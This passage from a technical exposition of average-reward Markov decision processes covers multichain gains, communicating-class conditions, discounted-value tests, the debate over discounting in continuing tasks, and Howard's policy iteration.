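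Half of the runs from the starting state have a long-run average of 1, and the other half average 0. The gain is the expectation over both, 0.5, although no single run has that average. With one recurrent class, practically every run has the same long-run average, $\mu\cdot r$, which is also the gain.

Lee and Ryu (2026) give a similar general formula in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, writing the limiting matrix in blocks. Within each recurrent class, every row equals that class's stationary distribution. The row for a transient state is a mixture of these distributions, weighted by the probability of ending up in each class. If $T$ contains the transition probabilities among transient states and $S_i$ those from transient states into class $i$, the probabilities of ending up in class $i$ are the row sums of $(I-T)^{-1}S_i$. Suppose that at each step the chain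 stays in the starting state above with probability 0.8, moves to the paying state with probability 0.15, and moves to the other state with probability 0.05. Then $(I-T)^{-1}$ is $1/(1-0.8) = 5$, the expected number of steps spent at the start. The probability of reaching the paying state is 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, which is also the gain.

A single recurrent class guarantees a constant gain, but it is necessary only if the gain must be constant for every choice of rewards. For a particular choice, two recurrent classes can have the same gain if their rewards happen to have the same long-run average.

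### Sorting decision processes by their chains

Each policy gives a decision process its own chain, so there are several possible conditions. Some restrict every policy, and others require only that a suitable policy exist.

| Process | Condition | Gain of a given policy | Optimal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | Under every stationary policy, all states form one recurrent class | Constant | Constant |
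| Unichain | Every stationary policy has one recurrent class, possibly with transient states | Constant | Constant |
| Communicating | Some policy leads from any state to any other | May depend on the start | Constant |
| Weakly communicating | The same, apart from states that are transient under every policy | May depend on the start | Constant |
| Multichain, in the widest sense | None | May depend on the start | May depend on the start |

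The table runs roughly from the narrowest class to the widest, but neither the unichain class nor the communicating class contains the other. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) sets out that every irreducible process is both unichain and communicating, and that processes of either kind are weakly communicating. The machine with an installation state is unichain but not communicating, because nothing leads back to installation. A process with two states and a free choice at each step between staying and switching is communicating but not unichain, because a policy that always stays has two recurrent classes.

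Every unichain process is weakly communicating. To see why, suppose a process is not weakly communicating. Then some policy makes a state $j$ recurrent, although no policy leads to $j$ from some other state $i$. The states reachable from $i$ form a set that excludes $j$ and that the process cannot leave under any policy. Under the policy that makes $j$ recurrent, the chain therefore has one recurrent class inside this set and another that contains $j$, so the process is not unichain.

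The meaning of "multichain" varies between papers. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish a strict sense, for a process in which at least one policy has two or more recurrent classes, from a loose sense that covers every process. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses the loose sense. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (2025) reserves the word for processes that are not weakly communicating. The stay-or-switch process is multichain under the first two definitions but not the third, so whether a theorem "for multichain processes" covers it depends on which definition the paper uses.

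The unichain condition fails easily in practice. If we join two separate unichain processes by adding one action that leads across and another that leads back, the result is weakly communicating but usually no longer unichain, since a policy that uses neither action keeps the processes separate. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025) gives a realistic example, modeling the maintenance of a system with spare parts working in parallel. The model is always weakly communicating, but in some configurations a policy has two recurrent classes. Parts fail one at a time and go straight into repair, so the system never moves from one class to the other.

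### Why weak communication fixes the optimal gain

The two states of the stay-or-switch process are A, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and B, which gives 0. Four policies choose a definite action in each state.

| Action in A | Action in B | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | 1 | 0 |
| Stay | Switch | 1 | 1 |
| Switch | Switch | ½ | ½ |
| Switch | Stay | 0 | 0 |

The gain of the always-stay policy depends on the starting state, but the *optimal* gain does not. An agent that starts in B can move to A and stay there, and the reward lost in that one step does not affect the long-run average.

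The same reasoning applies to every weakly communicating process. Some policy, started in some state, achieves the highest gain possible across all policies and states. That gain is a weighted average over the policy's recurrent classes, so at least one of them, $C$, must have a gain at least as high. A new policy can keep the same actions inside $C$ and, in each state outside it, choose an action that has some chance of bringing the process a step closer to $C$. Weak communication guarantees that such actions exist except in states that are transient under every policy, and the process eventually leaves those states. Because there are finitely many states, the process then reaches $C$ with probability 1, so every starting state has the gain of $C$ under this new policy.

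Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, explain that an agent in a weakly communicating process can always undo its mistakes. They contrast this with a robot that descends a steep slope and cannot climb back, or takes a risky route and permanently damages its parts. Suppose the robot can earn an average reward of 3 on the plateau above the slope and 1 in the valley below. Its optimal gain is then 3 if it starts on the plateau and 1 if it starts in the valley.

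For processes like this one, Yu and Heidt use a decomposition due to John Bather. It splits the states into those that are always transient and subsystems within which the process can move freely. Each subsystem has its own constant optimal gain, so one can treat it as a separate average-reward problem. The remaining decision for each subsystem is whether to settle there or leave by one of its exits. On the plateau, this means comparing 3 with 1.

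If we swap the rewards, so that the plateau is worth 1 and the valley 3, the robot should descend, and its optimal gain is 3 from every starting state. So the optimal gain can be constant without weak communication. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, argues that weak communication is still the natural condition, since it is the most general one that doesn't require working out the optimal gain first. He calls the optimal gain "generically constant" if the rewards that make it vary with the starting state form a set of volume zero, and proves that this happens exactly when the process is weakly communicating.

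The argument just given proves one direction. For the other, suppose that some policy makes $j$ recurrent and that no policy leads from $i$ to $j$. Suppose also that the reward is positive in $j$ and zero, or very slightly less, everywhere else. From $j$ a policy can get a positive average by returning repeatedly, while from $i$ the average can't be above zero. Small changes to these rewards preserve the difference, so the set of rewards that produce it has positive volume. Tsitsiklis motivates the definition as a way to disregard "numerical accidents", such as two disconnected subproblems that happen to have the same optimum. But constancy without weak communication need not be an accident of this kind. In the slope example, it persists for every choice of rewards that makes the valley better than the plateau.

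### A test that uses discounted values

There is also an exact condition for a given set of rewards, stated in terms of discounting. Let $V^*_\gamma(x)$ be the highest discounted value that any policy achieves from state $x$, and $g^*(x)$ the highest gain. For a finite process, according to Sennott, in *Average Reward Optimization Theory for Denumerable State Spaces*, the following are equivalent:

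1. The optimal gain $g^*$ is the same from every state.
2. For some reference state $z$ there is a finite $L$ such that $|V^*_\gamma(x) - V^*_\gamma(z)| \le L$ for every state $x$ and every γ between 0 and 1.
3. Every choice of reference state has such an $L$.

The proof follows from the expansion of discounted value. For a fixed policy π, the difference between $V^\pi_\gamma$ and $g^\pi/(1-\gamma)$ is continuous in γ and tends to the bias as γ approaches 1, so it never exceeds some constant $C_\pi$. There are only finitely many policies that choose a definite action in each state. Let $C$ be the largest of their constants. The best of these policies attain the optimal discounted value and the optimal gain from each state, so taking the maximum over them gives

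$$\left|V^*_\gamma(x) - \frac{g^*(x)}{1-\gamma}\right| \le C \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and all } 0<\gamma<1.$$

*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) obtains the same bound in this way, policy by policy and then by a maximum. Comparing two states, we find that

$$V^*_\gamma(x) - V^*_\gamma(z) \quad\text{lies within } 2C \text{ of}\quad \frac{g^*(x)-g^*(z)}{1-\gamma}.$$

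If the optimal gain is constant, the fraction is zero and the values of any two states differ by at most $2C$. If the gain varies between states, the fraction grows without limit for some pair of states as γ approaches 1, so no $L$ works. By the triangle inequality, a bound for one reference state gives a bound at most twice as large for any other.

In the stay-or-switch process, the optimal values are $1/(1-\gamma)$ from A and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ from B, which differ by 1 at every $\gamma$. The values of the always-stay policy differ by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but Sennott's condition concerns only optimal values. The pair of absorbing states with rewards 1 and 0 offers no choice of action, so the optimal values themselves differ by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the condition fails.

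Applying the test at a single discount factor is risky because $L$ can be very large. Suppose that switching costs a fee of 1,000. Switching from B is now worthwhile only if the discounted earnings in A exceed the fee, and the difference in optimal values becomes the smaller of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and 1,001. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, the same as for the two absorbing states. The two cases give different results only above γ ≈ 0.999. At γ = 0.9999, the difference is 1,001 with the fee and 10,000 for the absorbing states. The optimal gain with the fee is still 1 from both states, since even a large fee is paid only once.

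Sennott uses the equivalence to motivate the assumptions she needs when there are infinitely many states, where bounds of this kind no longer hold automatically.

### A slow leak

A chain can satisfy the condition and still be very close to violating it. Take a state that pays 1 at every step but leaks with probability ε to an absorbing state that pays 0. Its discounted value satisfies $V_\gamma = 1 + \gamma(1-\varepsilon)V_\gamma$, so the scaled value is

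$$(1-\gamma)V_\gamma = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon}.$$

If ε is positive, the absorbing state is the only recurrent class, and the gain is 0 from both states. If ε = 0, there are two recurrent classes, with gains 1 and 0.

| Leak probability ε | Scaled value at γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.999 | At γ = 0.9999 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0 |
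| 0.001 | 0.910 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0 |

With ε = 0.001, the process stays in the state for 1,000 steps on average. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, so a leak within it is unlikely and the scaled value, 0.91, is far from the gain. At γ = 0.9999 the horizon is ten times the average stay, and the scaled value drops to 0.09. The scaled value shifts toward the gain when the horizon and the average stay are about equal.

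The size of the bias shows how close the failure is. The leaking state earns $1/\varepsilon$ in total before it leaks, so when ε = 0.001 its bias is 1,000 and Sennott's $L$ must be at least 1,000. $L$ is finite for every positive ε, but it grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

We can also treat ε as part of a policy, where the decision-maker chooses at each step to leave with probability ε and otherwise stays. For each such policy, the scaled value converges to the gain. But however close γ is to 1, some policy has an ε so small that its scaled value is still near 1 while its gain is 0, so convergence is not uniform over policies. The gain jumps from 0 to 1 when ε reaches 0, although the discounted value at any fixed γ changes smoothly with ε.

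Randomization makes this possible. A finite process has finitely many policies that don't randomize, and the constant $C$ in the proof above covers all of them. For a randomized policy, the constant may depend on its action probabilities, as *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* notes, and here it is $1/\varepsilon$.

Montúfar and Rauh (2017), in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, prove that the convergence is uniform if every policy, including randomized ones, gives an irreducible and aperiodic chain. Under this assumption, the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, which determines how fast the effect of the starting state fades, is below 1 for every policy and varies continuously with the policy. Since the set of policies is closed and bounded, the eigenvalue's absolute value has a maximum below 1, so a single rate of convergence holds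 for all policies. In the leaking chain, the eigenvalue is $1-\varepsilon$, which can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Montúfar and Rauh warn that without the assumption, an optimal policy may not exist if the decision-maker can't fully observe the state. For example, suppose that in the stay-or-switch process the decision-maker can't tell A from B, remembers nothing and starts in B, and that each switch reduces the reward by 1. A policy is then a probability $p$ of switching. For any positive $p$, the process spends half its time in each state, and the gain is $\tfrac12 - p$. Lowering $p$ therefore raises the gain, but at $p = 0$ the process never leaves B and the gain is 0, so no policy attains the supremum of $\tfrac12$.

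A fully observed finite process always has an optimal policy, but the jump still causes trouble for algorithms that adjust a policy in small steps. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik note that a slight change of policy can change the average reward drastically, which can make gradient-based methods inefficient. Lee and Ryu show that jumps can occur only at policies that give some action zero probability. Among policies that give every action a positive probability, the division of states into transient states and recurrent classes is always the same, and the gain varies continuously.

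Lee and Ryu's own algorithm therefore searches only among policies that give every action a positive probability, and its guarantee compares the result with the best of those. This guarantee is weak in the choice between staying and leaving, because every such policy leaves eventually and has a gain of 0, whereas always staying has a gain of 1. In a weakly communicating process, such policies can get arbitrarily close to the optimal gain, because some optimal policy has a single recurrent class and adding a little randomness to its actions changes its stationary distribution only slightly. In the stay-or-switch process without fees, for instance, switching from A with probability 0.001 and from B with probability 0.999 gives a gain of 0.999.

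### How hard the conditions are to check

Weak communication is easy to check when the transition probabilities are known. The check uses a graph with an arrow from one state to another wherever some action makes that move possible. It removes the states that are transient under every policy, along with any actions that lead back to them, and then tests whether every remaining state can reach every other. Feinberg and Yang, in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*, credit Lodewijk Kallenberg with an algorithm that takes on the order of $A N^2$ operations, where $N$ is the number of states and $A$ is the total number of actions across all states.

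The unichain condition is much harder to check, because it concerns every policy and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Kallenberg asked in 2002 whether a polynomial-time check exists. Tsitsiklis showed that deciding whether some policy has more than one recurrent class is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time check would imply P = NP.

His proof turns a logic problem called 3SAT into a decision process. The problem is to find truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$". The process has two hubs, $a$ and $b$, and a "true" state and a "false" state for each variable. From each of these states, the policy must return to one of the hubs. Both hubs send the process to a random variable, where the policy chooses the "true" or "false" state and may choose differently depending on the hub. Hub $a$ also sends the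 process to random clauses, where the policy must pick one of the three terms and go to the matching state.

Every route keeps passing through a hub, so a policy can have two recurrent classes only if neither hub leads to the other. For each variable, hub $a$ must then use one of the two states and hub $b$ the other. We take a variable to be true if $a$ uses its "true" state. A clause can lead back to $a$ only through a state that $a$ uses, which means through a true term. So a policy with two recurrent classes exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

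The graph of possible moves isn't enough to tell whether a process is unichain. Feinberg and Yang compare two processes with the same graph, each with four states and three actions per state. In the first, each action leads with certainty to a different one of the other three states, so a policy can create two separate loops, one between states 1 and 2 and the other between states 3 and 4. In the second, each action leads to two of the other three states with probability ½ each. Any recurrent class then needs at least three states, so two such classes can't fit in four states, and only this second process is unichain.

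Many applications have extra structure that lets the check run in polynomial time. This is true if every action has only one possible outcome, since the process is then unichain exactly when every two loops in the graph share a state. It is also true if the process has a state that is recurrent under every policy, such as the empty buffer in many queueing models, or a state where some action lets the process remain forever. In the last two cases, Feinberg and Yang work out whether any policy can avoid the special state. They delete every action that might lead there, then every state that has no actions left, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, and so on. The process is unichain exactly when no states are left.

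For the machine with a scrapyard, the scrapyard is the special state. If every kind of maintenance leaves some risk of scrapping, the procedure deletes all actions for both a running machine and one under repair. No state remains, so the process is unichain, with an optimal gain of 0. If some kind of maintenance removes the risk entirely in both states, the machine can avoid the scrapyard forever, and its optimal gain depends on whether it has already been scrapped.

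## Comparing policies without choosing a starting state

If every policy has one recurrent class, each policy's gain is a single number, so we can compare two policies by comparing their gains. A policy's discounted value is a list of numbers, one for each starting state, so one policy may be better than another from some states and worse from others. Whether this causes difficulty depends on how freely the decision-maker can choose a policy.

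### When one policy is best from every state

A decision-maker who sees the state of a finite process and can use any policy never has to specify a start, because some stationary policy has the highest discounted value from all states at once. A formula that Montúfar and Rauh prove explains why. Suppose we are thinking of replacing policy π with policy π′. Let $\varepsilon(s)$ be the change in discounted value if we use π′ for one step in state $s$ and then go back to π. If we use π′ forever, the value changes by the expected discounted sum of these one-step changes over the states that π′ visits:

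$$V_\gamma^{\pi'}(s) = V_\gamma^{\pi}(s) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\varepsilon(S_t)\,\Big|\,S_0=s\right].$$

If we are free to choose the new policy, we can limit changes of action to states where $\varepsilon$ is positive. Then no state's value falls, and at least one rises. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, repeated improvement must end at a policy that no change of action can improve. For any alternative to that policy, $\varepsilon$ is zero or negative in every state, so by the formula the alternative is no better from any starting state. The starting state can affect how two suboptimal policies compare, but it doesn't affect which policy is best.

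### A machine whose state is hidden

Now suppose the operator can't tell whether the machine is running or under repair, and keeps no record of the past. The operator has two actions. Action *a* is the original arrangement, which earns 4 per step while the machine is running and nothing during repairs. Action *b* earns 2.9 per step in either state, as if the operator leased the machine out for a flat fee. Breakdowns and repairs have the same probabilities under both actions.

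| $\gamma$ | Scaled value of *a*, starting running | Scaled value of *a*, starting in the shop | Scaled value of *b*, either start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.217 | 2.348 | 2.9 |
| 0.98 | 3.049 | 2.854 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 3.025 | 2.926 | 2.9 |
| Gain | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |

At γ = 0.9, *a* is better if the machine starts running and *b* is better if it starts in the shop. Switching from *b* to *a* earns an extra 1.1 at every running step and loses 2.9 at every repair step. An operator who could see the state would use *a* for a running machine and *b* for one in the shop, and would get a scaled value of 3.785 when the machine starts running and 3.546 when it starts in the shop. An operator who can't see the state can't get the gain at running steps without also taking the loss at repair steps.

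Choosing randomly between *a* and *b* doesn't remove the dependence on the starting state. If the operator uses *a* with probability $q$ at each step, the value changes linearly from that of *b* to that of *a* as $q$ rises, so the best $q$ is 1 if the machine starts out running and 0 if it starts in the shop. To choose a policy, the operator needs to know how likely each starting state is. If the machine starts out running with probability $p$, the scaled value of *a* is $2.348 + 0.870p$, which exceeds 2.9 only when $p$ is above about 0.635.

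Above γ ≈ 0.986, *a* is better from both states. Starting in the shop, *a* falls about 7.5 behind *b* in total reward but earns 0.1 more per step in the long run, so it takes about 75 steps to catch up, which is roughly the horizon of a discount factor of 0.986. More generally, two policies with different constant gains rank the same way from every starting state once the horizon is long compared with the difference in their biases divided by the difference in their gains. A large class of policies may include pairs with almost equal gains, though, so there may be no discount factor high enough for every pair.

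### Restrictions on memory and on the size of a policy

A process like the operator's is partially observable, because the agent receives an observation that may not identify the state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), studied policies that choose an action using only the current observation. They prove by example that there may be no such policy that is best from every state. In their example, two states look the same to the agent, but the best action is A in one and B in the other, and the payoffs are 100 and −100.

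Randomizing can also help under this kind of restriction, though it never does when the agent sees the state. In another of their examples, the agent cannot tell two states apart. In each state, one action moves to the other state and earns $R$, and the other action stays and loses $R$. The action that moves from one state is the action that stays in the other. An agent that always uses the same action earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every step. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected reward is zero at every step.

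The difficulty comes from the restriction to simple policies, which Singh and colleagues justify only by the amount of computation that more elaborate policies would require. They accept that the restriction makes their definition of an optimal policy "somewhat arbitrary". Even a little memory would help the machine's operator. If the operator uses *b* for one step after any step that earned nothing, and *a* otherwise, the gain is 3.25, compared with 3 for always using *a* and 3.725 for an operator who sees the state.

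Large problems restrict policies even if the agent observes everything. A program can't store a separate action for every possible camera image, so it computes its actions from a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. This is called function approximation. Adjusting a parameter to improve the action in one state also changes the actions in others. The operator's $q$ is an extreme case, with one parameter for both states. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that when policies are restricted in this way, usually none of the available ones is best from every state. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adopts the average reward for this reason, as its pricing algorithms handle a continuous state variable and can't represent every policy.

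One remedy is to fix a starting distribution $\nu$ and score each policy by $\nu\cdot V_\gamma$, the average of its discounted values over the possible starting states. Dewanto and Gallagher note that methods that adjust a policy's parameters to raise its discounted value already do this, and that the resulting policy may not be best for a different starting distribution. When every policy has one recurrent class, a policy with the highest gain in its policy class has the highest gain for every starting distribution.

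### Weighting states by how often the policy visits them

To combine the discounted values into one number, Singh and colleagues weighted each state's value by the long-run fraction of time that the policy spends there. With this weighting, the discount factor has no effect on the ranking of policies. They rejected weighting by the starting distribution because, in a problem with no end, it "pays undue attention to the starting observation".

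To prove this, let μ be the policy's stationary distribution, and multiply both sides of the Bellman equation $V_\gamma = r + \gamma P V_\gamma$ by it:

$$\mu\cdot V_\gamma = \mu\cdot r + \gamma\,\mu P V_\gamma = \mu\cdot r + \gamma\,\mu\cdot V_\gamma.$$

The last step uses $\mu P = \mu$. Rearranging gives

$$\mu\cdot V_\gamma = \frac{\mu\cdot r}{1-\gamma} = \frac{g}{1-\gamma}.$$

This holds exactly for every γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For the machine under action *a* at γ = 0.9, the weighted average is 0.75 × 3.217 + 0.25 × 2.348 = 3. At γ = 0.5 the scaled values are much further apart, at 3.714 and 0.857, but their weighted average is still 3. At γ = 0 they are the rewards, 4 and 0, and the average is again 3. So this score ranks *a* above *b* at every discount factor, including those at which *b* is better from the shop.

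A process that starts from its stationary distribution stays in that distribution, so its expected reward is $g$ at every step. The discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the expected discounted value is $g/(1-\gamma)$. We get the same result by following one long run and computing the discounted sum of future rewards at every step. Apart from those near the beginning, each reward has weight 1 in the sum that starts at its own step, $\gamma$ in the sum that starts one step earlier, $\gamma^2$ in the sum before that, and so on, for a total weight of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The average of all these sums is therefore $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average reward.

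Neither explanation requires the weights to be powers of γ. Naik and colleagues point out that any discount weights with a finite sum give the same result, as long as they don't depend on the state. Hyperbolic weights, which are roughly proportional to 1 over the delay, have an infinite sum, so the identity doesn't apply to them.

Dewanto and Gallagher credit the identity to Singh and colleagues and note that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto also prove it in their 2018 textbook. Sutton is also a co-author of Naik's 2019 paper, which uses the identity in a general argument against discounting.

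### The case against discounting as an objective

Naik and colleagues study continuing tasks, which don't break up into episodes, such as routing internet packets and controlling the temperature of a data center. They write that an optimization problem needs a set of candidates and a number that measures how good each one is. A discount-optimal policy is usually defined as one that is at least as good as every other from every state. This definition gives only a partial order, not such a number, so some policies, like *a* and *b* at γ = 0.9, are not comparable. This doesn't matter when the agent can represent every policy, but with function approximation, "the best policy that the agent can represent" may have no meaning.

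They then consider ways to turn discounted values into a score. Weighting by the starting distribution overemphasizes the beginning of a life that may be very long, and the agent may never return to its starting states. Any other fixed weighting evaluates the agent as if it started somewhere else, and someone has to tell the agent which weights to use. Weighting by the policy's stationary distribution gives the gain, whatever the discount factor. Letting γ approach 1 before choosing the policy also gives the gain. They conclude that the discount factor either makes the score a poor description of a continuing task or disappears from the score.

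Naik and colleagues say discounting could still be useful inside an algorithm. A program might estimate discounted values and choose its policy to maximize their average under the stationary distribution. The discount factor would then affect how well the program learns but not what it maximizes. They warn that common algorithms instead pick the action with the highest discounted value, which can lead to a different policy for each γ.

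In their example, only one state offers a choice. Going left earns 1 immediately, and going right earns 2 after a delay of five steps. Suppose both routes take five steps to return to the choice, and the 2 arrives on the fifth step. Then left has a gain of 0.2 and right has a gain of 0.4, but an agent that maximizes discounted value goes right only if $2\gamma^4 > 1$, which requires γ above about 0.84.

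*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) accepts the argument and adds that sensitivity to the starting distribution is undesirable in a task that continues indefinitely. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025) adjusts a policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the average reward, without first looking for an accurate value function.

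*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) criticizes discounting on grounds that apply even when the policy is unrestricted. In its example, an agent on a line of six positions can reach a goal in five steps that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no cost afterward, or stay at the far end forever at a cost of 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 11.4 for going to the goal and 10 for staying, so the agent stays. It goes to the goal only if γ is above about 0.916. Long-run average cost sensibly favors the goal, since it is 0 for reaching the goal and 1 for staying. But it ignores the cost of getting there, so the undiscounted total cost, which is finite for any route that reaches the goal, is a better score than either the discounted or the average cost.

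### Replies to the argument

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper, "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", overstates the result. Maximizing $\nu\cdot V_\gamma$ is an ordinary optimization problem once someone fixes a starting distribution $\nu$, even with function approximation. The disagreement is over whether $\nu\cdot V_\gamma$ is the right quantity to maximize.

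Naik and colleagues also hold that a single score for every policy guarantees that a best representable policy exists. For an infinite class of policies, this isn't true. The stay-or-switch process with hidden states and a fee of 1 per switch, for instance, has no policy with the highest gain. The discounted problem for the same process does have a solution. If the decision-maker starts in B and switches with probability $p$ at each step, the scaled discounted value is

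$$\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma+2\gamma p} - p,$$

which at γ = 0.99 has a maximum of about 0.405 at $p \approx 0.045$. Montúfar and Rauh show that, for a fixed starting distribution and γ below 1, the discounted score always changes continuously with the action probabilities, so some memoryless policy attains the maximum.

A more basic objection is that the stationary weighting changes with the policy. In the example with the two routes, with γ = 0.5, going left has a higher discounted value than going right from *every* state, including the states partway along the right-hand route. But by the identity, the weighted average ranks the policies by their gains, so going right scores twice as high. It scores higher because that policy spends much of its time in states where a reward of 2 is close, so those states count for more in its average. Montúfar and Rauh note more generally that a policy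 change can improve the value of every state without improving the average, because the two averages use different stationary distributions.

So the identity shows that one particular average removes the preference for early rewards, not that an agent which really has that preference should maximize the gain. To conclude that discounting has no role, we have to accept that average as the right one, and the reason to accept it is that we already care about long-run reward. Accepting it is usually reasonable for packet routing. But if interest or a real risk of stopping determines the discount factor, there is no reason to use an average that removes its effect.

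The identity also removes the start only if there is one recurrent class. Without that condition, we can multiply the Bellman equation by the limiting matrix instead of μ. Since $P^*P = P^*$, this gives

$$P^*V_\gamma = \frac{P^*r}{1-\gamma} = \frac{g}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the more general form that Dewanto and Gallagher use. The weights for a given start are now the corresponding row of $P^*$, so they may depend on the start. A policy may then have a higher gain than another from one state and a lower gain from a different one, so maximizing the average reward also requires a choice of start.

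The starting state should sometimes influence the choice of policy, even though Naik and colleagues want to remove that influence. An owner who buys the machine while it is in the shop and plans to sell it after 30 steps should choose *b*, which earns 87 by then, compared with about 82.5 for *a*. Policy *a* has the higher gain but catches up only after 75 steps, when this owner will already have sold the machine. Naik and colleagues accept that a fixed weighting of states could be useful in some applications, though they regard it as an extension of the usual reinforcement learning problem.

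There is also a class of continuing tasks for which weighting by the starting distribution is exactly right. Suppose that after every step, with probability $1-\gamma$, the process restarts from a state drawn from $\nu$. The stationary distribution $\tilde\mu$ of this restarting process satisfies

$$\tilde\mu = \gamma\,\tilde\mu P + (1-\gamma)\,\nu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde\mu = (1-\gamma)\,\nu\,(I-\gamma P)^{-1}.$$

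Its gain is therefore $\tilde\mu\cdot r = (1-\gamma)\,\nu\cdot V_\gamma$, the scaled discounted value averaged over the starting distribution. For example, if the machine had a 10% chance of being sent back to the shop at every step, regardless of its condition, its gain under action *a* would be 2.348, the same as its scaled discounted value from the shop at γ = 0.9. The operator should then choose *b*.

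Many tasks do restart, though not usually at random times. A game-playing program, for example, returns to the opening position for each new game. For such tasks, Dewanto and Gallagher recommend adding a state that sends the process back to a fresh start at the end of each episode, and then maximizing the gain of the whole cycle. The agent then keeps returning to its starting states, so the long-run average weights them by how often they occur.

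## Howard's method for finding the policy with the highest average reward

When every policy has one recurrent class, the best policy is the one with the highest of finitely many gains. Computing all of them is possible only for tiny problems. The office robot from the first section has 400 states, and with just two actions in each it would have about $10^{120}$ deterministic policies. Ronald Howard's method, policy iteration, avoids trying them all. It uses the relative values of one policy to choose which actions to change, then repeats this with the new policy.

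### Where the method comes from

The method goes back to Howard's thesis, *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (1958), which he wrote at MIT under the physicist Philip Morse, and to his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. In a later paper on the subject, Howard doesn't obtain the gain as a limit of discounted values. Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, starts from the total expected reward $v_i(t)$ that a process earns in time $t$ from state $i$. For large $t$ this total grows linearly:

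$$v_i(t) \approx v_i + g\,t.$$

The slope $g$ is the gain. It doesn't depend on the starting state, because Howard assumes a single recurrent class. The constants $v_i$ measure how good each starting state is. Discounting comes later in the paper, with its own equations and proof. Howard says discounting's most important effect is to avoid the linear growth.

In the 1962 abstract that Celebratio reprints, Blackwell credits Howard's book with solving the discounted problem and calls the undiscounted one "substantially more difficult". He treats the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones and presents this as an alternative to Howard's method, which suggests that Howard did not use that limit.

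Howard's 1964 paper does contain a limit of the same form. To find the long-run fraction of time in each state, he multiplies the exponential transform $\int_0^\infty e^{-st}f(t)\,dt$ of the state probabilities by $s$ and lets $s$ go to zero. He later points out that the same transform, applied to a stream of payments, gives its present value at the discount rate $s$. The limit is an Abel limit in continuous time, but Howard uses it for probabilities, not rewards.

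### One round of policy iteration

Suppose that every policy has one recurrent class. Howard's method starts from any policy and repeats two steps:

1. **Evaluation.** Solve $g + h = r + Ph$, the bias equation from earlier, with $h$ set to zero in one reference state. With $N$ states this gives $N$ equations for $N$ unknowns, the gain and $N-1$ relative values.
2. **Improvement.** In each state $s$, choose the action with the largest value of $r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')$. Keep the current action unless another is strictly better.

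The method stops when a round changes no action.

The test in the second step compares the total rewards from taking each action $a$ once and then following the current policy for a long time $n$. Each total is about $r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,[ng + h(s')]$, and the term $ng$ doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same for every action. The choice of reference state doesn't affect it either. Changing the reference state adds a constant $c$ to every relative value, which raises the test quantity of every action by $c$ because the probabilities of the next states add up to 1.

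Suppose the operator of the machine from the previous section can now see its state before choosing *a* or *b*. Using *a* in both states gives a gain of 3 and relative values of 10 for running and 0 for the shop. For a running machine, the test gives 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 for *a* and 2.9 + 9 = 11.9 for *b*. In the shop, it gives 3 for *a* and 5.9 for *b*. The operator therefore keeps *a* for a running machine and switches to *b* in the shop, which raises the gain to 3.725. Another round leaves both choices unchanged.

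### Why the gain never falls

Let $A$ be the old policy and $B$ the new one, and let $\varepsilon(s)$ be the amount by which the new action beats the old one in the test. The old policy's test quantity is $r_A + P_Ah_A$, which equals $g_A + h_A$ by the bias equation, so

$$\varepsilon = r_B + P_Bh_A - g_A - h_A.$$

Now average both sides over $\mu_B$, the stationary distribution of the new policy. Since $\mu_BP_B = \mu_B$, the two terms with $h_A$ cancel, and what remains is

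$$g_B - g_A = \sum_s \mu_B(s)\,\varepsilon(s).$$

The gain rises by the average improvement, weighted by the fraction of time the new policy spends in each state. For the machine, the improvement is 2.9 in the shop and zero elsewhere. The machine spends a quarter of its time in the shop, so the gain rises by 0.725.

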